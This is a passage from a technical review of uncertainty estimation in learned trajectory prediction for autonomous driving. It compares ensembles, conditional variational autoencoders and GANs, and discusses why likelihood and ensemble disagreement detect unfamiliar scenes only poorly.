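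In *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*, Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined three existing predictors, AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR, without retraining them together. For each scene, they averaged the most probable path from each predictor, weighting each path by the probability assigned to it. On nuScenes, this reduced the average displacement error to 2.25 metres, from 2.49 for the best single predictor, and the final error from 6.59 to 5.91 metres. On Argoverse 2, where MTR was much better than the other two, the gains over MTR were only about 4% and 1%.

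The improvement was larger in the hardest cases. On nuScenes, the average error over the 10% of scenes with the largest errors, selected separately for each method, fell by 13%. According to Thuremella and colleagues, the ensemble helped most when the predictors agreed on the manoeuvre but not on the exact path. Some of the gain may also come from predicting a path between two possible manoeuvres. If a car is equally likely to end up 10 metres to the left or to the right, a forecast of one turn is off by 0 or 20 metres, while the path in between is always off by 10. The middle path is never right, but it has the same average error and half the maximum error.

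Thuremella and colleagues list such in-between paths among their failure cases, along with scenes in which a wrong predictor with a high stated probability pulled the average towards its own path. As a warning signal, they compute a confidence of 1 / (1 + d), where d is the determinant of the covariance of the three positions. This confidence is low when one predictor turns and another goes straight. But the determinant measures an area, so if the three positions lie on a straight line, d is zero and the confidence is 100%, however far apart they are. Three predictors that disagree only about how far a car will travel along a straight road could therefore produce no warning.

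### Corrupted scenes on nuScenes

Distelzweig and colleagues pooled their networks' forecasts into a mixture and tested the resulting uncertainty more thoroughly. Besides the dropout versions of their three predictors, they trained a deep ensemble of three networks for each predictor and one mixed ensemble with a network of each type. The table shows the error of the best of five trajectories on the original nuScenes scenes and how strongly each kind of uncertainty correlates with that error.

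| Deep ensemble | minADE | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three PGP networks | 1.22 m | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Three LAformer networks | 1.20 m | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Three LaPred networks | 1.34 m | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| One of each | 1.22 m | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The correlation between total uncertainty and error was 0.15 to 0.27 for single networks and 0.21 to 0.37 with dropout. The deep ensemble had the highest correlation for each predictor, but even the best value, 0.39, means that uncertainty accounts for only about 15% of the variance in error.

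That is better than it sounds, because no forecast of uncertainty can predict the size of an individual error. Suppose errors along the road have a standard deviation of 1 metre in half of all scenes and 2 metres in the other half, and a predictor states both figures exactly. The correlation between the stated standard deviation and the size of the error is then also 0.39, since a wide distribution still produces many small errors. Measuring error by minADE lowers the correlation further. At a T-junction the entropy is high, but if the five trajectories include both turns, minADE is low whichever way the car goes. A planner can use such uncertainty to decide how much caution a type of scene deserves, but not to identify which individual forecasts will fail.

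Disagreement contributes little to these correlations. In three of the four ensembles, the aleatoric part, which is the average entropy of the single networks, correlates with the error nearly as strongly as the total uncertainty does. For LAformer, the correlation rose from 0.26 with one network to 0.39 with three, but the aleatoric part alone reached 0.38. Disagreement followed the error more closely than average entropy did only for LaPred, the least accurate of the three predictors.

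Distelzweig and colleagues then applied their four corruptions (reversed history, shuffled history, blanked history and deleted lanes) and combinations of them. The error of an ensemble grew less than that of a single network in most comparisons, and in every comparison for the mixed ensemble. Ensembles of one architecture were not clearly more robust than dropout. LAformer gained more from a deep ensemble, PGP gained more from dropout, and LaPred did equally well with both.

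The correlation between uncertainty and error weakened on most of the corrupted sets, though it strengthened on a few. It was usually higher for ensembles than for single networks, and always higher for the mixed ensemble. The epistemic uncertainty of the mixed and LaPred ensembles outperformed the disagreement score of Robust Imitative Planning, an earlier planning method, by the widest margins.

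Epistemic uncertainty was the most useful of the three quantities for detecting corrupted scenes. In the mixed ensemble, its median on every corrupted set except the one with blanked histories was above the upper quartile for the original scenes. An alarm set at that quartile would flag more than half of the scenes in those sets, but also a quarter of the original scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty rose in all the corrupted sets too, so the split did not isolate the uncertainty that came from unfamiliar scenes. The corruptions are synthetic, and a new city changes the inputs much less abruptly.

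### Motorways and unseen intersections

Chugh and Dorn compared dropout with a deep ensemble for X-TRACK, their motorway predictor. The ensemble had five members with slightly different designs, such as a wider encoder or a deeper decoder. They computed the errors from the mean trajectory.

| Measure on highD | Original network | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error | 0.56 m | 0.54 m | 0.44 m |
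| Final displacement error | 1.76 m | 1.79 m | 1.49 m |
| Correlation of uncertainty with error | – | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Negative log-likelihood | – | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of 95% regions, unadjusted | – | 67% | 62% |
| Coverage after adjustment | – | 95.7% | 95.4% |

The ensemble was clearly more accurate than dropout, but its uncertainty estimates were no better. Its likelihood was slightly worse, and its unadjusted regions missed the true position in 38% of cases instead of the intended 5%. Chugh and Dorn corrected the coverage by rescaling the regions on 685 held-out scenes, a method called conformal prediction. After rescaling, the ensemble's regions averaged 2.1 metres wide, compared with 2.6 for dropout, because its forecasts were more accurate. The training, adjustment and test scenes all came from highD, so the study did not test performance under distribution shift.

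It is also unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from averaging. In a side experiment with networks that output no variance, Chugh and Dorn measured an average error of 0.65 metres for five identical designs and 0.58 metres for five varied ones. Both errors are higher than the original single network's 0.56 metres. The change to a likelihood loss may therefore explain part of the improvement to 0.44 metres. A single network trained with that loss would have been a useful comparison.

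In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a real distribution shift using recordings from six intersections: one in Tianjin, one in Bulgaria and four in the United States. For each site, they trained five copies of GRIP++, a network that predicts one path per agent, and tested them on three-second forecasts at all six sites.

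When the training and test sites were the same, averaging the five members' paths reduced the error by 4% to 9% compared with the typical member. Dropout, with half of the units switched off, increased the error at five of the six sites. At Tianjin, the error was 0.41 metres for a single network and 0.39 metres for the ensemble. Networks trained elsewhere did far worse there. In the worst case, the error rose by 265% to about 1.48 metres for a single network, and by 221% to about 1.25 metres for the ensemble. The ensemble removed some of the extra error, but its error was still more than three times that of an ensemble trained at Tianjin.

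Disagreement among the five paths was higher at unfamiliar sites, broadly in line with the error. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that disagreement detects unfamiliar places. Shao and colleagues also found that disagreement at the familiar Tianjin site rose strongly with the agent's speed and acceleration, and some of the other sites had faster traffic. A fast car travels further in three seconds, so small differences between networks grow into larger distances even on a well-known road. The study did not compare agents at the same speed in familiar and unfamiliar places. It also could not separate very well the uncertainty that comes from having several plausible futures from the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, because each network returned only a single path, with no estimate of the spread around it.

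### Shared blind spots

The members of an ensemble have the same training data and loss, and usually the same architecture, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose every member's forecast in some unfamiliar scene is 3 metres too far along the road, and each member adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The members' forecasts differ by about 1 metre, while the averaged forecast is off by about 3. Adding more networks would average out the independent errors but not the shared 3-metre error, and an error estimate based on the members' disagreement would still be about 1 metre.

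Separately trained networks are likely to make the same errors when their training data contain an easy shortcut. Bahari and colleagues suspected that models predicted off-road trajectories on sharp bends because a car's past motion was enough to forecast most training scenes. Five networks trained from different random starts could all learn this shortcut, and if they did, they would all predict off-road trajectories on such bends.

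Nayak and colleagues trained three networks on public datasets, then used a depth camera to record pedestrians walking normally, fast or slowly, or turning left or right. The true path stayed within the predicted ellipses in four of the five cases but went outside them in the left turn. With so few recordings, this only illustrates how a whole ensemble can miss a manoeuvre.

Thuremella and colleagues' comparison of three predictors gives a better idea of how common shared errors are, even across architectures. For each predictor, they listed the 10% of scenes with the largest errors. Between 15% and 18% of each list also appeared on both of the other lists, and about a third appeared on neither. If the errors were unrelated, only 1% of a list would appear on both others and 81% on neither, though the researchers take their results as evidence that the predictors have different strengths.

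The predictors' errors in MTR's hardest nuScenes scenes support the same interpretation. AutoBot and Wayformer did better than MTR there, as expected, since the scenes were selected for MTR's large errors. Yet Wayformer's final error was 13.8 metres, about twice its average over all scenes, and AutoBot's was 13.9 metres, about 1.7 times its average. Some scenes are probably hard for any predictor because road users could plausibly move in several ways, so not all of the overlap is due to blind spots.

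### Accuracy and the detection of shift

Ensembles make better forecasts than their members, so they also look better on shifted data. This does not mean that disagreement detects the shift. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two effects in image classification. They measured the uncertainty of a forecast as U = 1 − Σ p², where the sum runs over the classes, and used the identity

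U of the averaged forecast = average U of the members + variance among the members

If one network gives a left turn a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, each forecast has U = 0.32. The average forecast of 50% has U = 0.5, and the difference of 0.18 is the variance.

As in earlier work, the variance was higher on shifted images, but the individual networks were also less certain about those images. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images for which the members had the same average uncertainty, and found almost identical variance. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with differences of a few percentage points at most. In the example above, a disagreement of 0.18 would not be evidence of an unfamiliar junction if familiar junctions with an average U of 0.32 usually show the same disagreement. Abe and colleagues also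 showed that exact Bayesian inference, in a case where it is possible, does give a higher variance on shifted data after the same correction. The failure therefore comes from the approximation that ensembles make, not from averaging over plausible models.

A larger single network could also replace the ensemble. One wider network had the same average error in its probabilities as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, both on familiar images and on a newly collected test set. The two approaches helped on mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the new set. Across more than 200 single models, performance on familiar images largely predicted performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a predictor, because a single network that matches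 an ensemble is not always easy to find.

No trajectory study discussed here made this comparison. The nuScenes results fit the argument in one respect, because average entropy accounted for nearly all of the correlation with error in three of the four ensembles. Trajectory prediction may still differ from image classification, because a trajectory network's predicted variance may not change at all on an unfamiliar road. Disagreement could then add more information. The decisive test would be whether members disagree more in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones when single networks predict the same uncertainty for both.

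### Mixed architectures, shared trunks and distillation

Mixing architectures is the most direct way to address shared blind spots. A network that represents the map as a graph of lanes and one that attends to nearby lane segments may rely on different shortcuts. On nuScenes, the mixed ensemble was no more accurate than three LAformer networks on the original scenes, but it was the most consistent under corruption, so accuracy on familiar data alone does not easily explain that advantage. In Chugh and Dorn's side experiment, 95% regions computed from disagreement alone had 25% coverage, which rose to 42% with varied designs. They caution that the varied networks also differed in size.

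Abe and colleagues found no such advantage when they combined different image classifiers of similar accuracy. On shifted images, these mixed ensembles did no better than single models that were equally good on familiar images. The two studies address different questions, since Distelzweig and colleagues compared their ensemble with its own members and not with a stronger single predictor. A mixed ensemble also can't remove errors that come from the common training data, such as errors in predicting trams when none of the recordings contain them.

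Mixing doesn't reduce the computation either. M networks need M training runs and M runs for every forecast. The three predictors of Thuremella and colleagues took 21, 17 and 64 milliseconds per scene on a data-centre graphics processor, and 101 milliseconds when run one after another. Running them in parallel would bring the time closer to the 64 milliseconds of the slowest but would require more hardware in the vehicle.

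One way to save computation is to share the trunk, the early layers that process the scene, and give each member only its own final layers, or head. If the trunk accounts for 90% of the work, five heads raise the cost to 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4 times that of one network instead of five times. BatchEnsemble, which Shao and colleagues mention as a cheaper alternative, shares nearly all the weights. Each member multiplies a common weight matrix, entry by entry, by a small pattern of its own:

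W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

Here r_m and s_m are two vectors and ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, each member adds only 2,000 numbers, so five members need 1.01 million weights instead of 5 million. Sharing weights makes the members less independent. If a shared trunk has discarded information about the tram tracks, no head can use it. Shao and colleagues describe the uncertainty estimates from BatchEnsemble as slightly worse than those from separate networks, and Abe and colleagues found that it was no more robust on images than its accuracy would predict.

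With distillation, the vehicle runs only one network for each forecast instead of the whole ensemble. Engineers first train the ensemble, then train a new network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's pooled forecast. For each scene x, they draw outcomes y from the ensemble's mixture and minimise the average of −log p_student(y | x). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested distillation for applications with little memory. Distelzweig and colleagues and Thuremella and colleagues propose it for trajectory prediction, but neither of these two studies tested it.

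A student trained this way learns the total uncertainty but not its source. Networks that agree and networks that contradict one another can have the same pooled forecast, so the student needs a second output, trained on the members' disagreement, to tell these cases apart. If the scenes used for distillation all come from familiar streets, where the members agree, the student has no examples of the high disagreement it should report at the tram junction. Engineers could add scenes from other cities, even without recordings of what the cars did next, because the ensemble supplies the target forecasts. But the student would still be a single network extrapolating to any kind of scene missing from the enlarged collection.

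## Conditional variational autoencoders: sampling futures from a hidden variable

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) generates several possible futures with a single network, whereas an ensemble averages over several networks. The CVAE draws a random hidden variable, z, and decodes it together with the scene into one possible trajectory, so repeated draws give different trajectories. Ideally, z represents factors that determine the outcome but that the sensors can't detect, such as which way the driver at the T-junction means to turn. The recordings contain no labels for z, so the network has to learn what z represents during training.

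### The training bound

Two parts of the model run in the vehicle. The prior p(z | x) gives the probability of each value of z in scene x, and the decoder p(y | x, z) gives the distribution of the trajectory y once z is fixed. Together they define the forecast:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | x) dz

This integral resembles the earlier sum over manoeuvres, except that the values of z don't correspond to named manoeuvres. Training should maximise log p(y | x) for the recorded trajectories, but the integral is hard to compute when z has many dimensions. Most random draws of z would decode to trajectories far from the recorded one and contribute almost nothing to an estimate of the integral. A CVAE therefore has a third network, the recognition network q(z | x, y), used only during training. It takes the scene and the recorded future and returns a distribution over the values of z that could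 have produced that future.

By Bayes' theorem, the following holds for every z:

log p(y | x) = log p(y | x, z) + log p(z | x) − log p(z | x, y)

Adding and subtracting log q(z | x, y), and then averaging over draws from q, gives

log p(y | x) = E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x)) + KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x, y))

The last term is unknown, but a KL divergence is never negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound, which training can maximise:

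log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term is high when z decodes to a trajectory close to the real one, so maximising it encourages z to carry information about the future. The KL term limits that information by pulling q towards the prior. If the prior is a trained network, the KL term also pulls the prior towards the values of z that fit the recordings.

Suppose z has two values with a prior probability of 50% each. The decoder maps one to a Gaussian centred 10 metres to the left and the other to one centred 10 metres to the right, both with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A recorded car ends up exactly 10 metres to the left. If q puts all its probability on the left-turn value, the first term is −0.92, the KL term is 0.69, and the bound is −1.61, which is the exact log-likelihood. If q stays at 50/50, the KL term is zero, but half the draws decode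 to the wrong turn and the bound falls to −101.

The mode probabilities come from the KL term. If 70 of 100 cars turn left in similar scenes, the average KL term is smallest when the prior assigns 70% probability to the left-turn value.

When predicting, the future is unknown, so the recognition network has no input. The predictor draws values of z from the prior alone and decodes each one. *IntTrajSim* (2025), a simulator of traffic at signalised intersections, uses this method. If the true probability of a left turn is 50%, the share of left turns among the draws has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 draws and 5 points with 100.

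### DESIRE: continuous z and a ranking stage

*DESIRE* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same standard Gaussian prior for z in every scene, so where left turns are likely, the decoder has to map a larger region of z to left turns. One recurrent network encodes up to two seconds of past motion, and during training another encodes up to four seconds of the true future. The decoder multiplies the encoding of the past, entry by entry, by weights computed from z, and outputs a trajectory.

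Sampling does not score the trajectories, so a second stage ranks the 50 samples. A network assigns each time step a reward based on the road layout, the agent's past motion and the sampled positions of other agents, and the sum of these rewards is the trajectory's score. The network also outputs a correction to the trajectory, and the scoring and correction then repeat. In training, the target for each score is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the largest distance between the sample and the true trajectory. The scores therefore rank samples by how close they are likely to be to the true trajectory, but do not estimate how often a manoeuvre occurs.

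Lee and colleagues tested the design on KITTI, a set of driving recordings from which they obtained only about 2,500 examples. The errors after four seconds were:

| Method | Single trajectory | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without z | 3.86 m | – |
| CVAE samples in random order | 6.16 m | 3.07 m |
| DESIRE, ranked and corrected | 4.45 m | 2.06 m |

With one guess, the network without z did best because it was trained to minimise the distance error directly. The best of the five DESIRE samples came much closer to the truth, but picking it requires knowing what the car did. The right-hand column therefore measures how well the samples cover the possible futures, and a planner could not achieve that error by following the top-ranked path.

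### Trajectron++: discrete z with explicit probabilities

Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectron++*, made z discrete, with 25 possible values. For each value, the decoder outputs a Gaussian over an agent's controls at every time step: acceleration and turning rate for vehicles, velocity for pedestrians. A simple motion model converts these into positions, which rules out cars that slide sideways. The forecast becomes a sum of 25 terms:

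p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The prior network outputs the probabilities of all 25 values of z, so there is no need to estimate them by counting samples. A planner can use the whole distribution, draw samples from it, draw only from the most likely value of z, or take the single most likely trajectory. Training sums over all 25 values, so it needs no random draws of z. But the values have no fixed meaning, and several may describe the same left turn. The probability of turning left is then the sum of their probabilities.

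The pedestrian tests involved a mild distribution shift, because Salzmann and colleagues trained on four sets of recordings and tested on a fifth. The average negative log-likelihood ranged from −2.53 on one set to 1.31 on another. Some of that range may reflect how hard pedestrians' movements are to predict in each place. On the hardest set, using a map reduced the share of sampled trajectories that ran into obstacles from 4.6% to 1.0%.

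### A separate estimate of confidence

*Uncertainty-Aware Driver Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2019) presents a system that forecasts what the driver of its own car will do, so that an assistance system can decide whether to intervene. Its predictor outputs a mixture of Gaussians over the coefficients of a polynomial path and is trained on the negative log-likelihood. Although the predictor is called "variational", it has no hidden variable or recognition network. A second network, which is more distinctive, estimates how large the forecast error will be.

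The system uses this estimate to choose between the learned predictor and a simple extrapolation at constant speed and turning rate. After three seconds, the two had average errors of 3.01 and 3.11 metres. Choosing between them reduced the error to 2.33 metres, close to the 2.17 metres possible with perfect choices. The second network also detected 82% of the cases in which both forecasts were off by more than 2.54 metres.

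This result is useful on familiar streets, where large errors have recognisable causes such as strong acceleration. But the training and test data came from the same 14 trips in three American cities. An error estimate learned from such data has to extrapolate on an unfamiliar road, just as a learned variance does.

### Recent CVAEs and the weight of the KL term

Several CVAEs from 2025 and 2026 model or simulate traffic instead of forecasting it on board a vehicle. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) reuses the hidden variable z from Trajectron++, which has 25 possible values. *Multi-Agent Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with a Transformer-enhanced Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2025) generates pairs of trajectories, and *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) models swerves around a crashed car. *Understanding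 traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) samples driver behaviour parameters for a simulation.

CVAEs also remain competitive as predictors. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared joint forecasts from several versions of one predictor on Argoverse 2. It tested the CVAE version with two values of β, the weight on the KL term. The error below is the average final error in the best of six forecasts for the whole scene, and the collision rate is based on agents whose predicted paths collide.

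| Version | Final error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, recombined | 2.46 m | 0.94% |
| Best decoder with six fixed modes | 2.20 m | 0.85% |
| CVAE, β = 0.05 | 2.06 m | 1.65% |
| CVAE, β = 0.5 | 2.09 m | 1.21% |

The CVAEs covered the true outcome better but produced more collisions. One cause is that the decoder receives z from the recognition network q during training but from the prior when making predictions. With a low β, these two distributions can differ, so some draws from the prior are values the decoder rarely received in training. When Konstantinidis and colleagues replaced one of the six draws with the prior's mean, the collision rates fell to 1.53% and 1.14%.

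A higher β brings the two distributions together but leaves less information in z. In a scene where one car had to yield, the samples with β = 0.5 were minor variations of one future, while those with β = 0.05 included yielding, turning left and driving straight on. The fixed-mode decoder's training corrects only the mode nearest to the truth, and in one of its other modes for this scene, both cars suddenly drove backwards.

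### Posterior collapse and missing modes

The extreme case is posterior collapse, in which the decoder stops using z. In the two-value example, the model reached a log-likelihood of −1.61 using z. A decoder that outputs a mixture of both turns without z also reaches −1.61, with a KL term of zero, so using z does not improve the bound. The forecast from such a decoder is still good, but if the decoder outputs only one path for each z, every draw after collapse gives the same path.

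In *PRISM*, Havrylov, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found this collapse in a network that plans the automated vehicle's own path directly from camera images. Different draws of z produced nearly identical trajectories, but the position error was still about 8% lower than with a comparable training method that had no random z. A test of accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the collapse. The researchers suspect it was caused by the design of the underlying planner and a recognition network that was too simple.

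Salzmann and colleagues try to prevent collapse by starting with a low β, so that z encodes as much information as possible, and then gradually raising β. They also add a term to the training objective that rewards mutual information between z and the scene.

Even a well-trained CVAE can miss a rare mode when it draws samples. If a car has a 2% chance of making a U-turn, the probability that 20 samples contain no U-turn is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. A 95% chance of at least one U-turn requires 149 samples. If exactly one of the 20 samples is a U-turn, the estimated probability is 5%, two and a half times the true value. If training has assigned a value of z to U-turns, Trajectron++ avoids this problem by computing that value's probability explicitly.

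### What the spread of the samples measures

The spread over z is one network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, made with fixed weights. In the earlier split of the total variance into E[v] + Var[m], Var[m] is the variance of the mean forecasts across networks, so it is zero for a single network, however many samples the predictor draws. A thousand samples from a CVAE describe its distribution more precisely than twenty do, but they provide no evidence that the distribution is right.

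At the junction with the tram line, a CVAE trained without trams might draw 90 trajectories that continue ahead at various speeds and 10 that turn off. All of them look like normal driving, and none stops for the tram. A second CVAE with different starting weights might return 100 nearly identical paths across the tracks. A planner cannot tell from either result that the scene is unfamiliar, because wide spreads also occur at ordinary T-junctions and narrow ones on straight roads.

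Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, trained Trajectron++ on the PUP driving dataset and also ran it on a second dataset, nuPlan. They compared it with a constant-velocity baseline. The table gives the average error of the best of five samples.

| Test data and horizon | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|
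| PUP, 3 seconds | 0.72 m | 1.29 m |
| nuPlan, 3 seconds | 0.33 m | 0.57 m |
| PUP, 8 seconds | 5.62 m | 5.17 m |
| nuPlan, 8 seconds | 4.71 m | 3.87 m |

Both methods had smaller errors on nuPlan, so its traffic was probably easier to predict. At eight seconds, Trajectron++ had a 9% larger error than the baseline on PUP and a 22% larger error on nuPlan. Its negative log-likelihood hardly changed, from 3.20 on PUP to 3.29 on nuPlan, so the change of dataset did limited harm on average.

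In one scene, Trajectron++ did not predict that a car behind the automated vehicle might turn right. HAICU did. It was trained on the same data and has almost the same architecture, but it also receives the probabilities that an agent is a car, a cyclist or something else. The training data were evidently sufficient to predict the turn, but nothing in the samples from Trajectron++ indicated that the turn was missing.

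### Low likelihood as a warning of unfamiliar input

A CVAE models p(y | x), so the likelihood of the actual trajectory, or the bound on it, can be computed only after the agent has moved. A low value then shows that the outcome was unexpected, which could serve as an alarm. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly monitor forecast errors to detect a shift. Such an alarm comes too late for the forecast in question, and a rare U-turn on a familiar street can also set it off.

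Judging a scene in advance requires a model of the inputs, p(x). An ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE), which has no condition, provides a bound on it:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The vehicle would then treat its forecast as unreliable whenever this value is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed a serious flaw in this idea. Three kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, all assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

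Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) confirmed the result in *Likelihood Regret*. They report negative log-likelihoods in bits per pixel value, so a lower value means a higher likelihood. All three models were trained on CIFAR-10. Glow is an invertible network with an exact likelihood, and PixelCNN predicts one pixel at a time.

| Test images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
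| House numbers | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| Constant images | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Random noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |

Judging familiarity by likelihood would flag noise as unfamiliar, but the blandest images have the highest likelihoods and so would count as the most familiar. When the VAE's likelihood was used to detect images of house numbers, its AUROC was 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

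Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a region can have a high density but contain almost no probability. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away because the region near the centre has so little volume. Kamkari and colleagues therefore combine the likelihood with an estimate of the number of directions in which the data can vary near a given input. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the underlying cause as unresolved.

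Driving scenes could have the same problem. The unusual road layouts in the *ControlledShifts* experiments were mostly plain, straight corridors. Judged by likelihood, such simple inputs might seem more familiar than the city streets in the training data.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different score for VAEs. For each test image, they keep the decoder fixed, adjust the recognition network to that one image, and measure how much the bound improves. The bound should improve little for a familiar image, because training has already found a good z for it. The AUROC rose from 16% to 88% for house numbers, and from 17% to 99.9% in a test with clothing and handwritten digits. The method requires a small optimisation for every input. Corrections that had worked well for Glow and PixelCNN were much less effective on VAEs, partly because a VAE's likelihoods differ less between datasets.

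Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, argue that the failure is mostly confined to images. They tested invertible networks on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. A simple likelihood threshold had an average AUROC of 86%, the best of 14 methods. They attribute this to the small number of features and the weak correlations between them. But they define failure relative to other methods, so one dataset with an AUROC below 50% did not count because most of the other methods did equally badly.

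A road agent's track falls between these cases. Five seconds of two-dimensional positions, recorded ten times per second, make 100 numbers, about as many as in a large tabular record. But successive positions are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. A full scene, with a map and other agents, is also much larger than a single track. The tabular results therefore give some reason for optimism about single tracks, but much less about whole scenes.

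### Adding uncertainty about the weights

Ensembles and Bayesian methods can estimate the epistemic uncertainty that a single CVAE does not capture. For example, several separately trained CVAEs may give different probabilities that the car at the tram line will stop.

The comparison has to use trajectories or manoeuvres, because the values of z do not correspond across networks. The seventh value might represent a left turn in one Trajectron++ and a stop in another. If each of five CVAEs draws 20 trajectories at an ordinary T-junction, their shares of left turns will also differ by chance, even if the underlying probabilities are identical. Each share will typically be about 11 percentage points from the true one. Using explicit probabilities for z avoids this sampling noise.

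Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the likelihoods assigned by separately trained generative models varied more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Measuring this variation detected unfamiliar images well but required training several models. For driving, *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* uses a Bayesian version of Trajectron++ that represents both kinds of uncertainty. The variable z represents the choice among futures, and the last layer's weights represent the model's lack of knowledge.

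## Generative adversarial networks and diffusion models: samples without stated probabilities

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a scene and random noise into one possible trajectory, as a conditional variational autoencoder does. Its training signal comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated trajectories from recorded ones. Diffusion models, which much recent work uses instead, also start from noise but remove it in many small steps. Neither kind of model normally outputs the probability of a trajectory. A planner has to estimate it by counting samples, and the estimate can be wrong in ways that depend on the training loss and the sampling method.

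### The adversarial game

The generator G receives the scene x and noise z and returns a trajectory. The discriminator D receives a scene together with a future and returns the probability that the future is a recorded one. Training looks for

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))]

where y is the recorded future and E is an average over the training scenes and the noise. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

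D(x, y) = p(y | x) / (p(y | x) + g(y | x))

where p is the true density and g the density of the generated trajectories. Suppose half the cars at the T-junction turn left, but 80% of the samples do. The best discriminator gives a left turn a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 38% chance of being real and a right turn 71%, so the generator can improve by producing more right turns. In theory the game ends when the frequencies match and the discriminator returns 50% everywhere.

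Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Social GAN*, applied this game to pedestrians. Their generator works in four steps:

1. An encoder, a recurrent network with the same weights for every person, condenses 3.2 seconds of positions into 16 numbers.
2. A pooling module combines each neighbour's numbers with that neighbour's relative position, passes them through a small network and keeps the largest value of each feature. The result has a fixed length however many people are present.
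3. The generator joins the person's own encoding, the pooled vector and the random vector z.
4. A decoder starts from this combination and outputs positions for up to 4.8 seconds.

The discriminator has its own encoder, which reads the past and the future as one sequence. Gupta and colleagues intended it to learn social rules and reject paths that break them.

### Mode collapse and the variety loss

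A generator often produces only a few kinds of trajectory that the discriminator scores as realistic, a failure known as mode collapse. The discriminator scores one trajectory at a time, so a left turn scores as realistic even if every sample is a left turn. Once the discriminator has learned to give left turns low scores, the generator can switch to producing only right turns instead of covering both. In the first version of Social GAN, changing the noise hardly changed the forecast.

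Gupta and colleagues therefore added a "variety" loss. For each scene the generator draws k trajectories, and only the one closest to the recorded path counts:

loss = min over the k samples of ‖true path − sample‖

The other samples add nothing to the loss, so the generator can spread them over different futures. The table shows average errors over five sets of recordings for 4.8-second forecasts made without the pooling module.

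| Predictor | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, one path | 0.70 m | 1.52 m |
| Social GAN without variety loss, one sample | 0.74 m | 1.54 m |
| Social GAN without variety loss, best of 20 | 0.67 m | 1.41 m |
| Social GAN with variety loss, best of 20 | 0.58 m | 1.18 m |

Pooling raised the errors slightly, to 0.61 and 1.21 metres, but in constructed scenes it eliminated some of the collisions predicted without it.

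Like Trajectron++, Social GAN was tested on recordings from a set left out of training. On HOTEL, one of the five sets, extrapolating each person's path in a straight line gave an average error of 0.39 metres with a single guess, compared with 0.72 metres for the best of Social GAN's 20 samples. People there evidently walked fairly straight.

The variety loss may not cure mode collapse. *Social Ways* (2019) tested several GANs on artificial trajectories with known modes. A plain GAN, one with an added squared-error loss and one with the variety loss over 20 samples all lost modes. Info-GAN, which rewards the generator when another network can recover part of the noise from its output, kept almost all the modes.

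*MG-GAN* (2021) identifies another problem with using a single generator. The generator is a continuous function of z, so if some values of z produce left turns and others produce right turns, the values in between produce paths between the two. *MG-GAN* calls these paths "out-of-distribution samples", meaning unrealistic outputs rather than unfamiliar scenes. To avoid them, it uses several generators and assigns a probability to each, much as Trajectron++ uses discrete values of z.

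### The square root of the true density

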